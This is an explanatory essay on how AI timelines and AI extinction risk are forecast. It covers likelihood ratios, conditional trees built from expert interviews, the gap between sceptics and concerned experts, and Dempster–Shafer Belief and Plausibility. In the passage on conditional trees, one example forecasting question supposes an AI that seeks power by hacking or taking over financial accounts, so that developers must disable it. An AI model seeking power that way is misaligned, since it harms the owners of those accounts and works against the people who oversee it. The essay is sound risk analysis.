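On Davidson's figures, the evidence needed is moderately strong. Moving from 13% to 50% by 2060 takes a combined likelihood ratio of about 7, and moving from 20% to 67% by 2100 takes a ratio of 8. Karnofsky also claimed a 15–30% chance that this is the most important century in human history, in one sense or another, which needs much stronger evidence if every century is equally likely to be the most important. If humanity lasts for 1,000 to 100,000 centuries, that prior is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in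 100,000. Even starting from 1 in 1,000, he would need a ratio of about 180 to reach 15%.

Karnofsky's reply is mostly historical. He argues that this century is not a random draw from all centuries, because the world economy has grown more in the past two centuries than in all earlier history and serious work on AI began only a few decades ago. That is a reasonable objection to treating all centuries alike. But Davidson's prior already accounts for how recently AI research began, so a forecaster who used both arguments would have to avoid counting that fact twice.

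The choice of period also affects the burden of proof for claims about economic growth. The world economy has grown by a few per cent a year for two centuries, which makes a sudden jump look unlikely, but over thousands of years growth has mostly sped up. One extrapolation of the longer record implied growth of more than 30% a year starting between 2043 and 2065. Karnofsky used this only to argue that very fast growth is not absurd. He did not treat it as a forecast, partly because the model behind it could not fully account for a change as sudden as the industrial revolution.

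*Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky’s AI timelines* checked Karnofsky's overall estimates against the reports and found them reasonable. This is some evidence that he summarised the reports fairly, but it can't show that the reports are right. Several came from the same organisation, so they may share assumptions. Karnofsky also doesn't say how much weight he gave each method, so it's hard to tell how much his estimate should change if one of them fails.

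### Asking what would change people's minds

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament with the mathematics olympiad question, has tried to make this kind of reasoning easier to inspect. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 specialists in AI and catastrophic risk and three superforecasters. They asked each person to estimate the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, and then to name earlier events that would change that estimate. A conditional tree is a diagram of these events that shows how much each would raise or lower the probability of extinction.

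A dramatic event can be less useful to forecast than a milder one if it is very unlikely to happen. Suppose, with invented figures, that a forecaster puts the chance of extinction at 3%. She would raise her estimate to 12% if a certain accident happened, which she thinks has a 10% chance, and lower it to 2% if it did not. Learning whether the accident happened would change her estimate by an average of 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 1, or 1.8 points. An event that would raise her estimate to 50%, but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening, would change it by an average of less than 0.1 points. The institute calls this kind of measure the value of information.

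A forecaster who fills in a tree also commits to likelihood ratios in advance. Going from 3% to 12% after the accident multiplies the odds by 4.4, and going from 3% to 2% after a quiet decade multiplies them by 0.66, so she has agreed beforehand to treat either outcome as evidence of that strength.

McCaslin and colleagues turned the interviews into 75 precise questions. One is whether, by 2050, developers will have to try to disable an AI, at a cost of more than $5 million, because it has been seeking power, for example by hacking or taking control of financial accounts. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely some of these events were and how much each would change their estimate of the risk of extinction. They did the same for the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. Among questions with answers due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times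 as informative as those from the websites.

Even so, the best question, about large-scale deaths caused by AI and a poor response to them, would remove only about 6% of the superforecasters' uncertainty about extinction, on average. The best of the popular questions would remove about 0.3%. There were only eight superforecasters, and they sometimes spent no more than a minute on an answer. The results also depend on people's predictions of how they would change their minds, which nobody can check until the events happen or fail to happen.

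Trees can still help people find out why they disagree. A post called *conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests putting one's own probabilities into the structure of someone else's argument, since correcting a flawed model is easier than building a new one. If two people use the same tree and get very different totals, they can see which branch accounts for the difference.

In 2023 the institute also brought together 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics to discuss why they disagreed. The concerned group put the risk of an AI-induced existential catastrophe at 25% and the sceptics put it at 0.1%, according to *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The concerned group was more willing to rely on multi-step theoretical arguments, which the sceptics tended to doubt. Both groups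 also relied on the past. The sceptics felt that sweeping changes tend to be slow, while the concerned group pointed to cases of a more intelligent species driving a less intelligent one extinct.

The two groups therefore disagreed both about how much to trust mechanisms and about which past cases to use. Distrust of long arguments can't easily explain the whole gap. Suppose an argument implies a 30% risk if it is sound. Someone who gives it only a 1% chance of being sound should still put the risk at 0.3% or more, three times the sceptics' estimate. To reach 0.1%, a sceptic must either be almost certain that such arguments are wrong or disagree with particular steps.

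### Questions for historians and philosophers

Fisher and Severini think people can't settle such disputes by technical knowledge alone. They identify three questions that everyone who forecasts AI's long-term effects has to answer, whether or not they notice:

- Can an intelligence that isn't biological exist, and could people recognise it?
- How far back should a forecaster look for patterns, and how far ahead can she predict?
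- Will technology as a whole grow faster, keep a steady pace, or stagnate?

They describe the third question as a race between innovations and bottlenecks. If innovations overcome bottlenecks faster than new bottlenecks appear, progress speeds up, as Kurzweil expects. If the two keep pace, growth stays roughly steady, and if bottlenecks multiply faster, progress slows down.

They think nobody can answer these questions by scientific proof. That is too strong for the third question, at least for AI software, because the experiments that Ho and Whitfill propose could provide real evidence. On the second question, a forecaster can use the weighting rule to reduce a trend's weight gradually as the horizon grows, instead of choosing a fixed limit. The economist Daron Acemoglu, for example, used a fixed limit when he estimated AI's economic effects, looking no more than ten years ahead.

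Philosophy's contribution is clearer on the first question, where Chalmers set aside Searle's objection by defining intelligence more precisely, without new data. History can help us decide whether a pattern applies. Modis, for example, expected internet use to level off at about 72%, but by early 2025 it had reached around 92% in the United States and was still rising. Fisher and Severini accept an S-curve for a quantity with a natural maximum, but object to assuming the same shape for the whole history of technology, where unpredictable events matter a great deal.

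They want philosophers of history, science and technology to join debates about AI, along with political theorists and people who study the nature of knowledge. They partly blame universities for their absence, because academics have often dismissed questions about very long periods, especially those from the technology industry. The discussion then developed without the criticism that academic publication would have provided.

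Karnofsky agrees that technical experts are not enough. He compares relying only on AI researchers to forecast transformative AI to asking solar or oil companies to forecast climate change. But he doubts that this forecasting would suit a normal academic field, since it is more like predicting an election than studying how governments work. A historian can explain why factories were slow to use electric motors, but someone still has to use that explanation to estimate how likely the same delay is for AI, and check that the estimate is consistent with the other probabilities in the forecast.

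### Belief and plausibility

Lohn thinks a single probability hides too much when ignorance is the main problem. He asks readers to imagine a six-sided die. They have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. Someone who assumes that the hidden sides resemble the visible ones would put the probability of rolling a star at 1/3. But the hidden sides could all be blank or all have stars, so the probability could be as low as 1/6 or as high as 2/3.

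Lohn uses Dempster–Shafer theory, which names these two limits. "Belief" is the strength of the evidence for a claim, here 1/6. "Plausibility" is 1 minus the strength of the evidence against it, here 4/6. The gap between them, 3/6, is ignorance. If someone turned over the hidden sides, the gap would disappear and both numbers would equal the ordinary probability.

Lohn proposes asking AI experts for three numbers that add up to 1: how certain they are of a catastrophe, how certain they are that there won't be one, and how much they don't know. He calculates the probability by dividing the first number by the sum of the first two. An expert who reports 0.25, 0.75 and 0 therefore has the same 25% probability as one who reports 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996, even though the first has enough evidence to think a catastrophe unlikely and the second knows almost nothing. Plausibility, which is the sum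 of the first and third numbers, is 25% for the first expert and 99.7% for the second.

The sceptics and the concerned group could have agreed on the evidence for a catastrophe, even with a 250-fold gap between their estimates. Lohn shows that they could both hold a Belief of 0.05% if the sceptics had strong evidence against a catastrophe and the concerned group had almost none. He doesn't claim that they thought this. The groups' stated reasons suggest that their Beliefs did differ, and nobody asked them for the other numbers.

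The method also makes double counting easier to see. Suppose two experts each report 70% ignorance, with Beliefs of 4.5% and 6% that a catastrophe will occur. If they have separate evidence, combining their opinions with Dempster's rule, a common method, gives a Belief of 7.8% and lowers ignorance to 50%. If they have read the same articles, Lohn recommends a form of averaging that gives a Belief of 5.2% and leaves ignorance at 70%, because the second opinion adds no new evidence.

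The answer can depend heavily on what the experts mean by their numbers. Suppose one expert gives a catastrophe 15% and another gives it 20%, based on independent evidence. If the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance, their combined Belief in a catastrophe is 32%. If the remainders represent belief that no catastrophe will happen, Dempster's rule gives 4.2%, because each expert has supplied strong evidence against one. In this second case, Yager's rule, which treats conflict between the experts as ignorance, gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%.

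Dempster's rule can also produce strange results when experts disagree. Suppose one doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis, another is 99% sure that it is concussion, and each gives the remaining 1% to a brain tumour. The tumour is the only diagnosis that both allow, so the rule treats it as certain, although both doctors thought it very unlikely. Lohn acknowledges that the rules can have paradoxical results and that no single rule is always best.

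He also concedes that people still have to put numbers on things they can't know. They have had much more practice judging probabilities than Belief and Plausibility, so the new numbers could be less accurate. His main aim is to improve how people think and talk about risk. Even without using the mathematics, he suggests, people can respond to an expert's probability by asking how strong the evidence is for the event and how strong it is against it.

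### When a range is better than one number

A single probability is enough for some decisions. Suppose a government can spend $5 million on a precaution that would prevent a $100 million loss if a certain technology arrives within ten years. The precaution is worth buying if the chance of arrival is above 5%. One adviser has good evidence that the chance is 10%. Another thinks it is equally likely to be 1% or 19%, which also averages 10%. If the government must choose now, it should buy the precaution on either adviser's estimate, for an average net benefit of $5 million.

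The difference matters if the government can wait for a study that would show which of the second adviser's figures is right. It would then buy the precaution only if the chance was 19%, which would raise its average net benefit from $5 million to $7 million. The study is therefore worth up to $2 million, provided that the delay does no harm. If the first adviser's 10% is reliable, the study would add no useful information.

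A range is also useful when people with different costs will use the same forecast. Davidson's method gives a ten-year chance of AGI of roughly 1% to 6%, depending on the first-year chance. Any value in that range justifies a precaution that is worthwhile at 0.5% and rules out one that needs a 10% chance. If the threshold is 3%, the decision depends on the disputed part of the forecast, and better evidence would be worth obtaining.

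Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose AI policies that suit a range of risk estimates and would do more good than harm even if the risk were negligible. A reader of their essay asked whether the policies shouldn't also help if the risk is high. By that standard, an inexpensive policy that works well when the risk is 0.1% may be inadequate when it is 25%. If no available policy works well at both risk levels, officials have to decide which mistake would be worse, and they could not settle that by averaging the two estimates more precisely.
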